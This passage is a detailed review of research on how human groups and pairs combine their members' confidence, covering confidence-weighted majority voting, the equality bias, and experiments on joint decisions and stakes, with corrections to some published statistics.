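|---|---|---|---|
| I | fair 96% | fair 95% | fair 83% |
| II | biased 75% | biased 70% | biased 61% |
| III | biased 67% | biased 65% | biased 58% |
| IV | fair 55% | biased 54% | biased 52% |

An exponent below 1 also changes the group's overall confidence, which the name "equality effect" does not suggest. It shrinks weights above 1, which correspond to confidence above 73%, and enlarges weights below 1. If three members choose the same answer with 59% confidence each, the group's confidence would be 75% under CWMV and 82% with β at 0.67 and γ left at 1. The estimate of γ therefore depends on the estimate of β.

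### Which published figures hold

The article gives γ a mean of 0.53, a median of 0.62 and quartiles of 0.55 and 0.74. Seven numbers cannot have all these properties. With that median and those quartiles, the mean would be about 0.56 even if the smallest value were 0 and the two largest were equal.

The appendix lists γ for groups 1 to 7 as 0.62, 0.51, 0.38, 0.52, 0.46, 0.61 and 0.59. The mean is 0.53, as the article reports, but the median is 0.52 and the quartiles are 0.48 and 0.60. The median and quartiles that the article prints for γ are those of β, whose seven estimates are 0.68, 1.23, 0.53, 0.80, 0.23, 0.62 and 0.57. For β, the article gives a median of 0.74, which is the upper quartile, and quartiles of 0.38 and 0.95, which are the confidence interval for the mean. The correct median of β is 0.62. The errors do not affect either mean, but they make γ look higher and more variable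 than it was.

### Does β differ from 1?

Since β cannot go below 0, random errors alone would make its average positive. Meyen and colleagues therefore shuffled the members' confidences, so that they were unrelated to the group's answers, and estimated β again, 1,000 times in all. Of these estimates, 95% were below 0.4. The groups' average of 0.67 is well above that, so the groups did use confidence. There is little sign of this in group 5, which had a β of 0.23.

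It is less certain that β is below 1, which would mean that groups weigh their members more equally than CWMV does. Six of the seven estimates are below 1, and the 95% confidence interval for the mean runs from 0.38 to 0.95. But a formal model comparison is inconclusive. Meyen and colleagues used the Bayesian information criterion, which measures fit with a penalty for each extra parameter (lower is better). The full model, which gives each group its own β, scored −101, and the model with β fixed at 1 scored −102. The Bayes factor of 0.71 very slightly favours the simpler model. The full model fit better by 16.9 points, but the penalty for its seven extra parameters is about 17. A test without that penalty favours the full model (p = 0.018).

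The second table suggests why the data are inconclusive. Setting β to 0.67 moves the prediction by one point in scenario I, four in II, two in III and eight in IV. The groups' reports scattered around the fitted model by about 11 points. With only three trials per scenario in each group, shifts of that size are hard to detect.

In the other two comparisons, the full model is more than 1,000 times better supported than the alternative. A model with β fixed at 0, which is MV with an adjustable confidence, scored −63, and a model with γ fixed at 1 scored −59. In all seven groups, γ was below 1. The evidence that groups state less confidence than CWMV is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they weigh their members more equally.

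### Why the weights might look more equal

If β really is below 1, the obvious interpretation is that members give each other a more equal say than their confidence warrants, as pairs do in the experiments described in the next section. In *Information-Theoretic Perspectives on Unconscious Priming and Group Decisions*, Meyen (2021) calls this an "equality effect" rather than a bias, because social considerations that the formula leaves out, such as a wish to give everyone a say, may explain it. Meyen also cites the political scientists Austen-Smith and Banks, who argued in 1996 that a member may have good reason to misreport their private judgment to swing the group's decision. If B argues harder than a 58% belief deserves, the group may give B more weight, which would lower the fitted β even if nobody favoured equality.

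A majority may also count for more than the sum of its members' confidence, which Örnólfsson, Ahrens and colleagues (2026) consider likely in *Investigating the impact of background noise on collaborative decision-making*. In scenario IV, an extra log odds of only 0.18 for the side with two votes, about the same as a fourth vote at 55%, would be enough to reverse the CWMV answer.

*How wise is the crowd* (Pfänder, De Courson and Mercier, 2025) reports six experiments with 1,197 British participants. People judged informants who agreed with each other to be more accurate and more competent, and did so less when the informants shared a systematic bias. Inferring accuracy and competence from agreement is reasonable, but CWMV already counts the agreement when it adds the two votes, so a group that also raised its opinion of B and C because they agreed would count it twice.

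Scenario III, where the most confident member belongs to the majority, could help distinguish these explanations. Equal weighting lowers the group's confidence from 67% to 65%, while a bonus for the majority would raise it. But the difference is small, and a low γ would lower confidence in either case.

Members may also distrust each other's confidence. They had met for a half-hour experiment and could not check whether someone else's "80%" meant the same as their own. A sensible listener who suspects that high ratings are often inflated and low ones often too modest will move them all towards the middle, which is what a β below 1 does to the weights. When a group gives only a joint answer, researchers cannot tell which members discounted whose confidence.

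One possible explanation is measurement noise. The formula uses the confidence that members entered on the scale, but the group responds to what they say aloud. A member may enter 81% and then sound hesitant, or enter 58% and argue firmly. Even if the group weighed what it heard exactly as CWMV prescribes, the entered numbers would predict its decisions imperfectly. In the shuffling test, where the numbers carry no information, β usually comes out below 0.4. Numbers that carry some of the information would tend to produce a β between that range and the value CWMV predicts. Meyen and colleagues checked that their method recovers the right β from simulated data, but their simulated groups combine the entered confidences directly, so the check does not cover this possibility.

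In *Action-based confidence sharing and collective decision making* (Coucke, Heinrich and colleagues, 2024), members of groups of two, three or four looked at the same four blurred patterns, privately picked the odd one out and rated their confidence. Without speaking, they then moved markers across a shared touchscreen until all the markers rested on the same option. Cardboard barriers hid everything but their arms. Here too, a member's answer was more likely to become the group's when the member had been more confident, but confidence made less difference in larger groups. That smaller effect fits a β below 1, but CWMV would produce roughly the same pattern, because each additional vote makes it easier to outweigh any one member.

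Coucke and colleagues also found that group accuracy improved from the first half of a session to the second while individual accuracy did not, apparently because the groups were learning to share what they knew. Their groups had 64 trials, and Meyen and colleagues' groups had twelve. A β estimated from twelve trials may describe people who are still learning to use each other's confidence.

### Why groups might state less confidence

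The simplest explanation for γ is caution. Three people who agree may be reluctant to announce 96% after a few seconds of flashing disks, and saying 83% instead cost them almost nothing under the payment rule. They may also have treated their three sequences as overlapping evidence. The sequences were independent, but outside the laboratory people who agree have often seen the same things, and a group that carried over this expectation would move from adding log odds towards averaging them.

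The response scale is another possible explanation. Individuals and groups understated strong evidence by almost the same amount, with slopes of 0.78 and 0.79. Where the evidence supported 96%, the groups' line was at about 83%. So groups may have been no more timid than their members and simply had stronger evidence to understate. They did differ at the other end, since the groups' line was at 47% and the individuals' line was at 55% where the evidence supported 50%.

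Noise in the individual reports can also lower γ. The highest CWMV predictions tend to come from trials on which members happened to report too much confidence. If the discussion corrects some of these errors, the group's confidence will be lower than predicted. Log odds also rise faster as a report approaches certainty, so errors that average out in percentage points still make the weights too large on average. For a member whose evidence justifies 76%, a report 13 points too high adds 0.94 to the weight, while a report 13 points too low removes only 0.62. Averaged over these two errors, the weight is about 14% too large.

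That cannot explain everything, since the groups also stated less confidence than the disks justified, and reporting error doesn't affect that comparison. But a wrong group's 60% confidence counts as 40% in the comparison, so every wrong decision lowers the groups' average, whatever confidence they stated. Real groups were wrong on 20 of the 84 trials, so these errors account for part of their apparent underconfidence. A group that knows its members may have misread a fast sequence is also right to claim less confidence than someone who had counted every disk.

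### The closest follow-up

No replication of the coin experiment seems to have appeared by late 2026. Örnólfsson and colleagues came closest, with ten Danish triads and a modified version of the same model. Participants privately answered lists of 28 general-knowledge questions, discussed the whole list for up to ten minutes, and then answered again privately. Each triad talked under both quiet and noisy conditions, to test whether loud background noise changes how people use what others tell them.

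Because there was no joint answer, the model predicts each member's later confidence as a weighted sum of the log odds that the three members first gave, with a separate weight for each. Nearly all the weights were positive, so members did move towards one another's views. Noise changed the weights, but in no consistent direction. Members' weights were more equal in the quiet condition, but this does not bear on β, because equal weights have a different meaning in this model. Here the weights multiply log odds, so three equal weights describe a member who uses everyone's confidence in the same proportions as CWMV. In the model of Meyen and colleagues, perfect equality describes a group that ignores confidence altogether. The difference between conditions also disappears when Örnólfsson and colleagues leave out two groups with implausible weights.

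Their model drops the exponent β, so it cannot be used to check the estimate of 0.67. To study a problem that affects both experiments, the team simulated data with known weights and made one member's reports systematically too high or too low. When that member understated their confidence, the model underestimated how much the other members relied on themselves. Mild distortions had little effect on the estimates, and most of the 30 participants' reports seemed only mildly distorted.

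### The same evidence, divided differently

Meyen and colleagues propose an experiment that would isolate β. In Scenario II, one member has good evidence, at 76%, and the other two have almost none, at 51% for the opposite option. CWMV combines these into 75%. It would also give 75% if all three members favoured the same option at 59%, since the total evidence is the same and only its distribution among the members changes. The rules predict different levels of group confidence in "biased".

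| Rule | One at 76%, two at 51% against | Three agreeing at 59% |
|---|---|---|
| CWMV | 75% | 75% |
| Slating | 76% | 59% |
| Averaging | 58% | 59% |
| β = 0.67 and γ = 0.53 | 61% | 69% |

This design separates the effect of β from the effect of caution. A group that weighed its members as CWMV does but had a γ of 0.53 would report about 64% confidence in both cases. Only unequal treatment of the two distributions creates a gap, and the fitted model predicts one of eight points, with more confidence when the evidence is spread evenly.

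The test could use the same disks, since seven red out of eleven justify just over 59%. It would need more trials, though, because the seven groups together saw each scenario only 21 times. With reports that scatter by 11 points, an experimenter would need about 30 trials of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting an eight-point gap. The students' errors would raise that number, because a sequence that justifies 59% will quite often lead someone to answer "fair", and then the three no longer agree. Finding a gap would also not explain it, since groups that favour equal say and groups that are swayed by a majority should both be more confident when all three members agree.

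## Pairs judging the same image: whose answer wins

In the coin experiment, the strong and weak sequences rotated among the three students, so nobody was consistently better informed. In most groups, some members are better at the task, so the same stated confidence is stronger evidence from one person than from another. Psychologists have studied these differences mainly with pairs who look at the same images. When two people disagree, slating, averaging and CWMV all pick the more confident person's answer, so these experiments test whether real pairs do the same, and whether they should.

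### The contrast task

Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010), in *Optimally interacting minds*, showed pairs of people two displays, one after the other. Each lasted 85 milliseconds and contained six striped patches in a circle. In one display, one patch had slightly higher contrast than the others, and each person privately decided which display contained that patch. If both chose the same display, that became the pair's answer. If they disagreed, they talked until they settled on an answer. In most of the experiments, they then learned which display was correct.

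The contrast difference varied from trial to trial, so Bahrami and colleagues measured performance by sensitivity instead of the percentage of correct answers. For each person, they plotted how often the answer was "second" against the contrast difference, counted as positive when the odd patch was in the second display and negative when it was in the first. The curve rises from near 0% for large negative differences to near 100% for large positive ones. Someone who can detect small differences switches answers over a narrow range, so their curve is steep. Sensitivity, s, is the curve's steepest slope. If a person's impression equals the true difference plus a random error with standard deviation σ, then s = 1 / (σ√(2π)), so halving σ doubles the sensitivity. The pair's sensitivity is measured the same way from the pair's answers.

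### What partners might tell each other

Bahrami and colleagues compared four assumptions about what partners share. Each predicts the pair's sensitivity from the members' sensitivities, s₁ and s₂. The last two columns give the predictions for equal partners and for partners with sensitivities of 1 and 0.3.

| What the partners share | Pair's sensitivity | Partners at 1 and 1 | Partners at 1 and 0.3 |
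|---|---|---|---|
| Choices only, and they toss a coin | (s₁ + s₂) / 2 | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| Choices only, and they learn from feedback whom to follow | the larger of s₁ and s₂ | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Confidence | (s₁ + s₂) / √2 | 1.41 | 0.92 |
| What each saw and, separately, how reliable it is | √(s₁² + s₂²) | 1.41 | 1.04 |

The third row is the weighted confidence sharing model. In this model, x is a person's impression of the contrast difference, and it is positive if it favours the second display. Confidence is x/σ, where σ is the size of that person's usual error. The pair adds the two confidence values and answers according to the sign of the total. When the partners disagree, the total takes the sign of the value further from zero, so the more confident partner wins, as in slating.

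If the true difference is D, one person's x/σ has mean D/σ and standard deviation 1. The sum of two people's values has mean D/σ₁ + D/σ₂ and, if their errors are independent, standard deviation √2. Dividing the mean by the standard deviation gives a signal-to-noise ratio of D(1/σ₁ + 1/σ₂)/√2. Since sensitivity is proportional to 1/σ, the pair's sensitivity is (s₁ + s₂)/√2, where s₁ and s₂ are the individual sensitivities.

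The fourth row gives the optimal rule, which an earlier model by Sorkin and colleagues assumed groups could approach. It weights each partner's impression by 1/σ², which amounts to multiplying each partner's confidence by that partner's sensitivity before adding. A weak partner's opinion then counts for little, and the pair never does worse than its better member.

Suppose a person with a sensitivity of 1 judges a given contrast difference correctly 84% of the time. Two such people who share confidence are right 92% of the time, which is the optimum. Now pair one of them with someone whose sensitivity is 0.3 and who is right only 62% of the time. The two disagree on 42% of trials, and on those trials the stronger partner is right 77% of the time but the more confident one only 72%. Overall, the pair is right 82% of the time, compared with 84% for the stronger partner alone and 85% for the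 optimum. According to the model, sharing confidence makes a pair more accurate than its stronger member only if the weaker member has more than √2 − 1, or about 41%, of the stronger one's sensitivity.

Adding up confidence is optimal in CWMV but can do harm in the sharing model, because the confidence that model adds up, x/σ, is not calibrated. At the same contrast difference, an x/σ of 1 means odds of 7.4 to 1, or 88%, from the stronger partner and 1.8 to 1, or 65%, from the weaker one, yet the sharing model treats the two as equal. If both partners reported those calibrated probabilities instead, CWMV would add their log odds and reach the optimum.

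### Pairs who talk

In the first experiment, both members of each pair saw identical images, and the weaker member was always more than half as sensitive as the stronger. The 15 pairs were significantly more sensitive than their better members, which rules out the models in which pairs toss a coin or follow the better partner. The two remaining models make almost the same prediction when partners are this similar.

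To distinguish the sharing model from the optimum, Bahrami and colleagues secretly added visual noise to the images of one partner, both partners or neither, varying this at random from trial to trial. The 11 pairs beat their better members when both partners had equally clear or equally noisy images. When only one partner had noise, the pairs showed no reliable gain, and most pairs below the 41% threshold did worse than their better member. The sharing model also predicts that a pair's gain rises linearly with the partners' similarity, with a slope and an intercept of 0.71. The fitted slope was 0.60 and the fitted intercept was 0.74. The optimum overestimated the sensitivity of the unequal pairs.

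In one further experiment, partners could see each other's choices but not communicate anything else, and the 14 pairs did no better than their better members, even with feedback on every trial. In another, 11 pairs could talk but received no feedback, and they still beat their better members. So the pairs needed to convey how sure they were on each trial, and they could do this without feedback.

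Pezzulo, Roche and Saint-Bauzel (2021), in *Haptic communication optimises joint decisions and affords implicit confidence sharing*, tested the model on 17 pairs who could not speak to each other. The pairs settled disagreements by moving two linked handles, which let each partner feel how hard the other was pushing. Pairs of similar sensitivity beat their better members, and the few pairs below the threshold did worse. The slope was 0.64 and the intercept 0.66. The pairs took about three seconds to agree, compared with about fourteen in a sample of the talking pairs. The partner who had answered faster in private determined the joint choice in about two thirds of cases.

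*Group decision-making is optimal in adolescence* reports enough data to check the formula on two more samples. In the younger group of adolescents, the weaker partner had on average 70% of the stronger one's sensitivity. The sharing model predicts that such a pair will be 1.20 times as sensitive as its better member, and the observed ratio was 1.13. In the older group, the weaker partner had on average 76% of the stronger one's sensitivity, the predicted ratio was 1.24, and the observed ratio was 1.25.

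### Replacing the conversation with slating

The participants in the 2010 experiments did not rate their confidence, so Bahrami and colleagues had to infer from the slopes that pairs followed the more confident partner. Bang and colleagues collected private confidence ratings from 29 pairs of friends, who judged 256 trials each. When partners disagreed, the computer picked one at random to decide for the pair. In 14 pairs this person saw only the partner's choice and rating, and in 15 pairs the two could also talk. Bang and colleagues applied slating to the private ratings and compared the sensitivity of the resulting answers with that of the pairs' own decisions.

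Slating did about as well as interaction when the weaker partner had more than 80% of the stronger one's sensitivity. Below that, interacting pairs did better than slating, and their advantage grew as the partners became less alike. Slating beat the better partner only when the weaker one had more than 60% of the stronger one's sensitivity, compared with a threshold of 41% in the sharing model. One reason is that the ratings carried little information. Their average association with correctness was 0.16 on a scale from −1 to 1. When a person gave different ratings to a correct answer and a wrong one, the correct answer had the higher rating only about 58% of the time.

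Interacting pairs could compensate for poor confidence ratings. Bang and colleagues calculated how well each person's confidence separated their correct answers from their wrong ones. The better a person's confidence did this, relative to their partner's, the more often the pair chose that person's answer after a disagreement. This relationship accounted for about a third of the variation between pairs. It doesn't prove that partners were judging each other's confidence. People who see the images better also tend to have more informative confidence, and the pairs got feedback after every trial, so they could have noticed who was right more often.

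None of the results differed between the pairs who talked as well as sharing ratings and the pairs who saw only ratings, so Bang and colleagues combined the two conditions. This comparison shows only that talking added nothing detectable to the ratings. *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* (Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues, 2012), which supplied these data, also included earlier pairs who talked without rating their confidence. Those pairs gained significantly more than the pairs who did both. Bahrami and colleagues suggest that rating one's confidence takes attention away from the conversation. The talk-only pairs were tested at a different time, so the samples may have differed in other ways. Still, collecting the ratings that a researcher needs for the formula may change how the real pair performs.

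Talking had the opposite effect when the partners were very unequal. In another experiment in the 2012 paper, the weaker partner received noisy images on every trial, and feedback made the gap obvious. The 15 pairs who talked performed significantly worse than their better members, while the 15 pairs who exchanged only ratings did not. Talking may make it harder to set aside a partner's opinion, perhaps because people feel obliged to treat each other as equals.

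### Equal say for unequal partners

Mahmoodi and colleagues (2015) measured this tendency directly in *Equality bias impairs collective decision-making across cultures*. Bang's doctoral thesis, *On Confidence in Individual and Group Decision-Making* (2015), describes the four experiments in full. In them, 98 pairs of male students did the contrast task, rated their confidence and saw each other's ratings, but did not talk. When partners disagreed, one of them, chosen at random, decided for both.

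To estimate how much weight that person gave the other, the researchers modelled each decision. They assumed that both partners used the feedback to keep a running estimate of how often each was right, p. A rating r runs from −5 for complete certainty about the first display to +5 for complete certainty about the second. The person who decides adds up

p(self) × r(self) + g × p(partner) × r(partner)

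and answers "second" if the total is positive. The number g is the weight given to the partner. Bang writes it as γ, but it is unrelated to the γ of Meyen and colleagues. Suppose you are right 65% of the time and choose "second" at level 2, while your partner is right 75% of the time and chooses "first" at level 3. Your side comes to 1.30 and your partner's to 2.25, so with g at 1 you should adopt your partner's answer. You would keep your own only if g were below 0.58.

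For each person, the researchers found the weight g that best reproduced their actual decisions and the g that would have made the joint decisions most accurate. The less sensitive partners gave the other person too little weight, and the more sensitive partners gave too much. In the first experiment, with 47 pairs from Denmark, Iran and China, the more sensitive partners adopted the other's answer on 41% of the disagreements they settled, and the less sensitive partners on 50%. This difference was in the right direction, but the best weights would have made it larger.

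The fitted weights were closer to 1 than the best weights, so the researchers called the pattern an equality bias. With a g of 1, the partners count almost equally, but the model still multiplies each rating by p, so someone who is right 60% of the time counts three quarters as much as someone who is right 80% of the time. With log-odds weights, the first person would count less than a third as much.

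Three follow-up experiments tested simpler explanations:

- Eleven Iranian pairs saw a running score of both partners' accuracy, in case people had lost track of who was better.
- In 23 pairs from Denmark and Iran, the researchers secretly made the images noisier for the weaker partner, in case the natural differences were too small to notice.
- Seventeen British pairs bet up to £1 on each answer, in case people had no reason to care about accuracy.

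The same pattern appeared each time and did not differ measurably between Denmark, China and Iran, which the team had picked because trust in strangers varies so much between those regions. In survey data, 71% of Norwegians and Swedes, 52% of Chinese and 11% of Iranians said that most people can be trusted. A university press release carried by Medical Xpress, *Assumptions of equality lead to poorer group decisions* (2015), described the bias as apparently a universal human trait. The experiments are weak support for that claim because they tested only male students aged 18 to 30 on one visual task.

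A more technical objection is that the researchers calculated the best weight from a whole session, while the participants had to work it out as they went along. If one partner was ahead only by luck, the other had no reason to defer more, but the calculation would still show them deferring too little. The added noise largely answers this objection because it created a real and lasting gap between the partners. Bang also compared the first and second halves of the main experiment and found no reliable movement towards the best weights, although 128 trials per half may be too few to reveal learning.

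Bang suggests that people may want to share responsibility for mistakes, or that the weaker partner wants to stay involved while the stronger one wants to seem cooperative. Equal weighting also takes little effort and does almost no harm when partners are similar, as friends and colleagues often are. The bias may be changeable. *Oxytocin Effect on Collective Decision Making* describes a randomised trial in which people given the hormone relied more appropriately on the better partner, but this effect came from an exploratory analysis and appeared only between 49 and 60 minutes after the dose.

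### Deference and equality at the same time

Other research finds that people do defer to confidence. In 1995, Thomas and McFadyen proposed the confidence heuristic: people with a common interest express more confidence the more they know, so listeners find confident people more persuasive. Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018) tested both claims in *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge*. In their first experiment, 28 pairs of students tried to pick a suspect from nine photographs. One partner had a composite picture that closely resembled one of the faces, and the other had a picture that resembled none. They could discuss the pictures but not show them to each other. The partner with the better picture tended to be more confident and to persuade the other, and the effect was much larger in a second experiment with geometric shapes. In this design, the more confident partner usually had the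 better evidence, so deferring to confidence was sensible.

Fu, Lee and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2017), in *When Confidence and Competence Collide*, studied what happens when confidence does not match accuracy. In about 12,600 online team games, players first guessed alone where a street photograph came from, then agreed on a joint guess by chat. More confident players had more influence even when their own guesses were no better than their teammates'. When a team's most accurate player was less confident than its least accurate player, the team did worse than equally able teams whose players judged their own accuracy correctly. Blanchard and colleagues point out that the pairs in Koriat's experiments also kept relying on confidence when it was misleading.

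A pair can defer to the more confident partner on each trial and still give unequal partners equal weight. This happens when they take every confidence rating at face value, as the sharing model assumes, and so make no allowance for one of them being a worse observer. For partners with sensitivities of 1 and 0.3, the optimum would give the weaker one's confidence only 0.3 times the weight of the stronger one's. The equality bias shrinks the difference between a good judge and a poor one across many cases, so it is not the same as a β below 1, which shrinks the difference between an 81% vote and a 58% vote on a single case.

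The experiments support the face-value account best where partners could not know which of them was less reliable, as in the 2010 experiment with random noise. When feedback revealed the gap, the pairs studied by Bang and colleagues outperformed slating, and the better partners in the equality-bias experiments adopted the other's answer less often than the weaker ones did. So people do take competence into account, though not enough. The best simulation of an unequal pair probably lies between slating, which ignores differences in competence, and the optimum, which uses them fully. The talking pairs who did worse than their better member in 2012 show that this position varies.

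How often people adopt a partner's answer doesn't show how pairs decide whose answer to use. The adolescents kept their own answer about half the time (49% in the younger group and 47% in the older). Equally able partners who always follow the more confident person would do the same, but so would partners who take turns or toss a coin.

### Few decisions, and few comparisons of them

In all of these contrast experiments, partners made a joint decision only after they disagreed. In the study by Pezzulo and colleagues, they disagreed on 850 of about 2,200 trials (39%). On the rest, the pair's answer was by definition the one both had chosen, so those trials cannot test a rule for whose answer wins. The procedure also prevents partners from discussing and abandoning an answer they initially agreed on, as real groups can.

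On the remaining trials, a rule and a pair can be equally sensitive or equally accurate and still choose differently. Bang and colleagues had the private ratings and joint decisions for every trial, but they compared slating with the pairs by sensitivity and did not report how often slating and the pairs chose the same answer.

In the equality-bias experiments, the fitted model predicted 83% of the joint decisions, trial by trial, compared with about 55% for always predicting that people keep their own answer. But the researchers fitted g to the same decisions they tested it on, and they did not report how many slating would have predicted without any fitting. Each decision was also made by one person who had seen a partner's rating, in pairs who never spoke. The results are evidence of how people weigh someone else's confidence, but only indirect evidence of what two people decide after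 talking.

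## How confident groups are after discussion

In pairs, only joint confidence can distinguish between slating, averaging and confidence-weighted majority voting (CWMV). The pairs that Bang and colleagues studied made no joint decision when they agreed, but Pescetelli and colleagues had pairs give a joint answer and a joint measure of confidence on every trial.

### Sixteen pairs and their stakes

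The participants were 16 pairs of men who already knew each other. They did the contrast task, in which one of two brief displays contains an odd patch. Each man watched his own half of a screen, and the computer adjusted the contrast so that he was right about 71% of the time. He then staked between 20p and £1 on his answer, in steps of 20p, which gives a confidence scale from 1 to 5. The two men then saw each other's answers and stakes, talked freely, and placed a joint stake on a joint answer. A right answer won the stake and a wrong one lost it.

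On the 156 ordinary trials out of 256, both men saw the same odd patch. Another 50 trials had no odd patch, and on the remaining 50 one man saw it in the first display and the other in the second. The men did not know about these blank and conflicting trials, and they got feedback only on the ordinary ones. They agreed on about 60% of the ordinary trials, close to the 58% expected if their errors were independent.

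Agreement raised the joint stake above the private stakes by more than disagreement lowered it, which fits how often the pairs were right. When two men who are each right 70% of the time agree, their chance of being right rises by 14 points, to 84%. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right, so deciding by coin toss would lower their chance by 20 points, to 50%. By talking, the pairs did much better than a coin toss, and disagreement lowered their accuracy by less than agreement raised it.

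### A map of private opinions

To compare whole patterns of stakes, Pescetelli and colleagues plotted trials by the two men's private stakes. The horizontal position is the higher stake. The vertical position is the other man's stake, positive if he chose the same answer and negative if he chose the other one. A trial on which one man staked 5 and his partner staked 1 on the opposite answer sits at (5, −1).

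The joint result always lies on the diagonal, because both men back the same answer with the same stake. If the pair stakes 4 on the first man's answer, the result is at (4, 4). An arrow to that point from (5, −1) shows that the first man moved down one step and his partner moved up five. Pescetelli and colleagues averaged the arrows that started at the same point, and the resulting map shows how pairs combined their private opinions.

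Each rule produces its own map. Slating works the same way with stakes as with confidence ratings. Maximising picks the same answer as slating but always stakes 5. Averaging takes the mean of the two signed stakes. Bounded summing adds the two signed stakes and caps the size of the total at 5, the most a pair could stake.

When partners stake the same amount on opposite answers, every rule chooses between the answers at random, and averaging and summing give the minimum stake. The table shows the results of the rules for four pairs of private stakes.

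| Rule | Agree, 3 and 2 | Agree, 2 and 1 | Disagree, 5 against 1 | Disagree, 3 against 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Slating | 3 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Maximising | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Bounded summing | 5 | 3 | 4 | 1 |

Partners who agree at 3 and 2 cannot separate summing from maximising, since both give 5, but partners at 5 against 1 can.

Real pairs moved towards the maximum stake when they agreed, much as maximising predicts, and towards each other when they disagreed, much as averaging predicts. Summing produces both patterns with a single rule, and its map looked most like the real one. Pescetelli and colleagues drew a separate map for each of the 16 pairs, and all of them resembled the map for summing, although some combinations of stakes never came up.

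### How good the evidence for summing is

The rules and the real pairs did not differ in accuracy, but their stakes would have earned sharply different amounts. Slating and averaging would have earned less than the pairs did, maximising more, and summing about the same. Across the 16 pairs, actual earnings correlated at 0.88 with what summing would have earned.

That correlation is weaker evidence for summing than it appears, because the rules choose almost the same answers and a pair that is often right earns well under any of them. Pescetelli and colleagues report the correlation only for summing, so it is unclear how much worse the other rules would have done. Total earnings can also match even when individual stakes do not. The maps are a more direct test because they compare stakes at each combination of private opinions. However, Pescetelli and colleagues judged the resemblance by eye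 and did not report how often summing predicted the exact stake.

The supplementary analysis also counts against slating. It measured how well each set of stakes separated right answers from wrong ones, and real pairs did better than slating and maximising but slightly worse than averaging and summing. Slating ignores useful information about whether the less confident partner agreed, and maximising stakes the same amount every time.

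The payment rule makes it harder to measure confidence by stakes. A pair that is right with probability p gains (2p − 1) times its stake on average. At 60%, a £1 stake gains £0.20 and a £0.20 stake gains £0.04. To win the most money on average, a pair should therefore stake £1 whenever one answer seems even slightly more likely than the other. The pairs did not do this, and separate tests of their aversion to risk and loss did not explain their stakes. Pescetelli and colleagues suggest that partners gave up money to tell each other how sure they were. In any case, a stake of 3 does not correspond to any particular probability, so CWMV cannot use it.

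### Where summing fails

If partners sum their private stakes, the gap between their joint stakes when they agree and when they disagree should be wider when the odd patch is visible. The men privately staked 2.82 on average on ordinary trials and 2.26 on blank ones. Two partners who staked these averages and agreed would together stake the maximum of 5 on an ordinary trial and about 4.5 on a blank one. If they disagreed, their equal stakes would cancel on either kind of trial. When Pescetelli and colleagues applied summing to the actual private stakes, the predicted gap was significantly wider on ordinary trials.

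Real pairs showed no such interaction. In the statistical model of their joint stakes, the effect of agreement differed between ordinary and blank trials by 0.01 of a step (standard error 0.09). The supplementary analysis suggests this is because opposing opinions did not cancel as completely as the summing rule assumes. After a disagreement, the rule predicts similar stakes whether or not there was an odd patch, but real pairs staked more when there had been one. A man who had seen the patch clearly may have kept some of his confidence even after his partner disagreed.

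A theory of optimal combination predicts the reverse, that agreement matters most when the image is uninformative. The data did not show that either. Blank trials are a poor test of this prediction, though, because the partner had seen nothing and so had no information to offer.

The conflicting trials show that joint stakes could reflect the quality of an agreement even when the partners had no reason to doubt it. When two men agreed on such a trial, one of them had to be wrong about what he had seen. Pairs who agreed staked less on these trials than on ordinary ones, although private stakes were about as high. This is probably because people tend to be less sure when they make a mistake, so the mistaken man brought a lower stake to the discussion.

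On each trial, the man who had staked more had more influence on the joint result. Men who had earned more so far did not have more influence, even though feedback was frequent. Following the higher stake works only if people generally stake more when they are right, and pairs whose private stakes better separated right answers from wrong ones tended to gain more accuracy from working together (a correlation of 0.59 across 16 pairs).

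### Seeing a partner's rating or talking

The men in that experiment saw each other's stakes and also talked, so we cannot tell what talking added. Blanchard and colleagues separated the two. They screened 1,189 people with two reasoning tests and picked out those who were habitually sure or unsure of their answers. Of their 105 pairs, 35 had two habitually unsure members, 35 had two habitually sure members, and 35 had one of each. The pairs met by video call and answered two-option general-knowledge questions.

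Everyone first answered alone and rated their confidence from 50% to 100%. In the no-contact condition, people then answered again. In the viewing condition, they saw their partner's answer and rating for five seconds and then answered again separately. In the talking condition, the two discussed the question until they agreed on an answer, and then each privately rated their confidence in it. The table averages results across the three kinds of pair.

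| Condition | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contact | 75.1% | 75.3% | 70.4% | 69.6% |
| Viewing | 75.4% | 81.7% | 70.3% | 74.0% |
| Talking | 73.8% | 82.9% | 66.0% | 68.6% |

Talking raised accuracy more than viewing did (9.1 points versus 6.4) but raised confidence less (2.5 points versus 3.7). Talking widened the gap between accuracy and confidence from 8 points to 14.

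Talking improved accuracy more than viewing did only when at least one member was habitually confident. Mixed pairs gained 10.3 points from talking and 4.6 from viewing, and confident pairs gained 10.4 and 5.9. Unsure pairs gained 6.6 points from talking and 8.7 from viewing, a difference too small to be reliable. Talking raised confidence by 4.0 points in confident pairs and by about 2 points in the others. An earlier study by Schuldt and colleagues instead found the largest rises in confidence among unsure pairs. Blanchard and colleagues attribute the conflict to that study's use of a single general-knowledge test to measure habitual confidence.

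The changes within a condition are more trustworthy than the differences between conditions, because each condition had its own set of questions and viewing always came before talking. Blanchard and colleagues also cut each set from 22 questions to 10 afterwards, because the full sets measured accuracy unreliably. Even before any talking began, people were about four points less confident in the talking condition.

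Blanchard and colleagues suggest that discussion keeps confidence down by bringing doubts into the open. The procedure could also explain this. After talking, both partners rated the same answer, even if one of them had just given up a different one, whereas in the viewing condition, partners who disagreed could each keep and rate their own answer.

### Ratings converge and escalate

Partners' ratings also moved closer together, which psychologists call confidence matching. Blanchard and colleagues found that the gap between two partners' ratings shrank by 6.8 points with viewing, 5.8 with talking and 0.3 with no contact.

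Convergence might help a pair by getting both members to use the same scale. In the viewing condition, pairs that converged more gained more accuracy, unless both members were habitually confident. But this relationship was no stronger than among people who had no contact, so it may only reflect answering twice. In talking pairs, convergence did not predict accuracy gains. Two people who have just agreed on an answer for the same reasons will tend to give it similar confidence ratings, whether or not it is right.

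Matching can also develop across trials. *Normative and Informational Confidence Matching* (Friedemann, Bang and Yeung, 2024) describes earlier work in which the average and spread of partners' confidence ratings grew more alike. When a pair uses slating to choose its joint answer, matching stops a partner who habitually gives higher ratings from winning nearly every disagreement. Matching is the best strategy when the partners are equally able.

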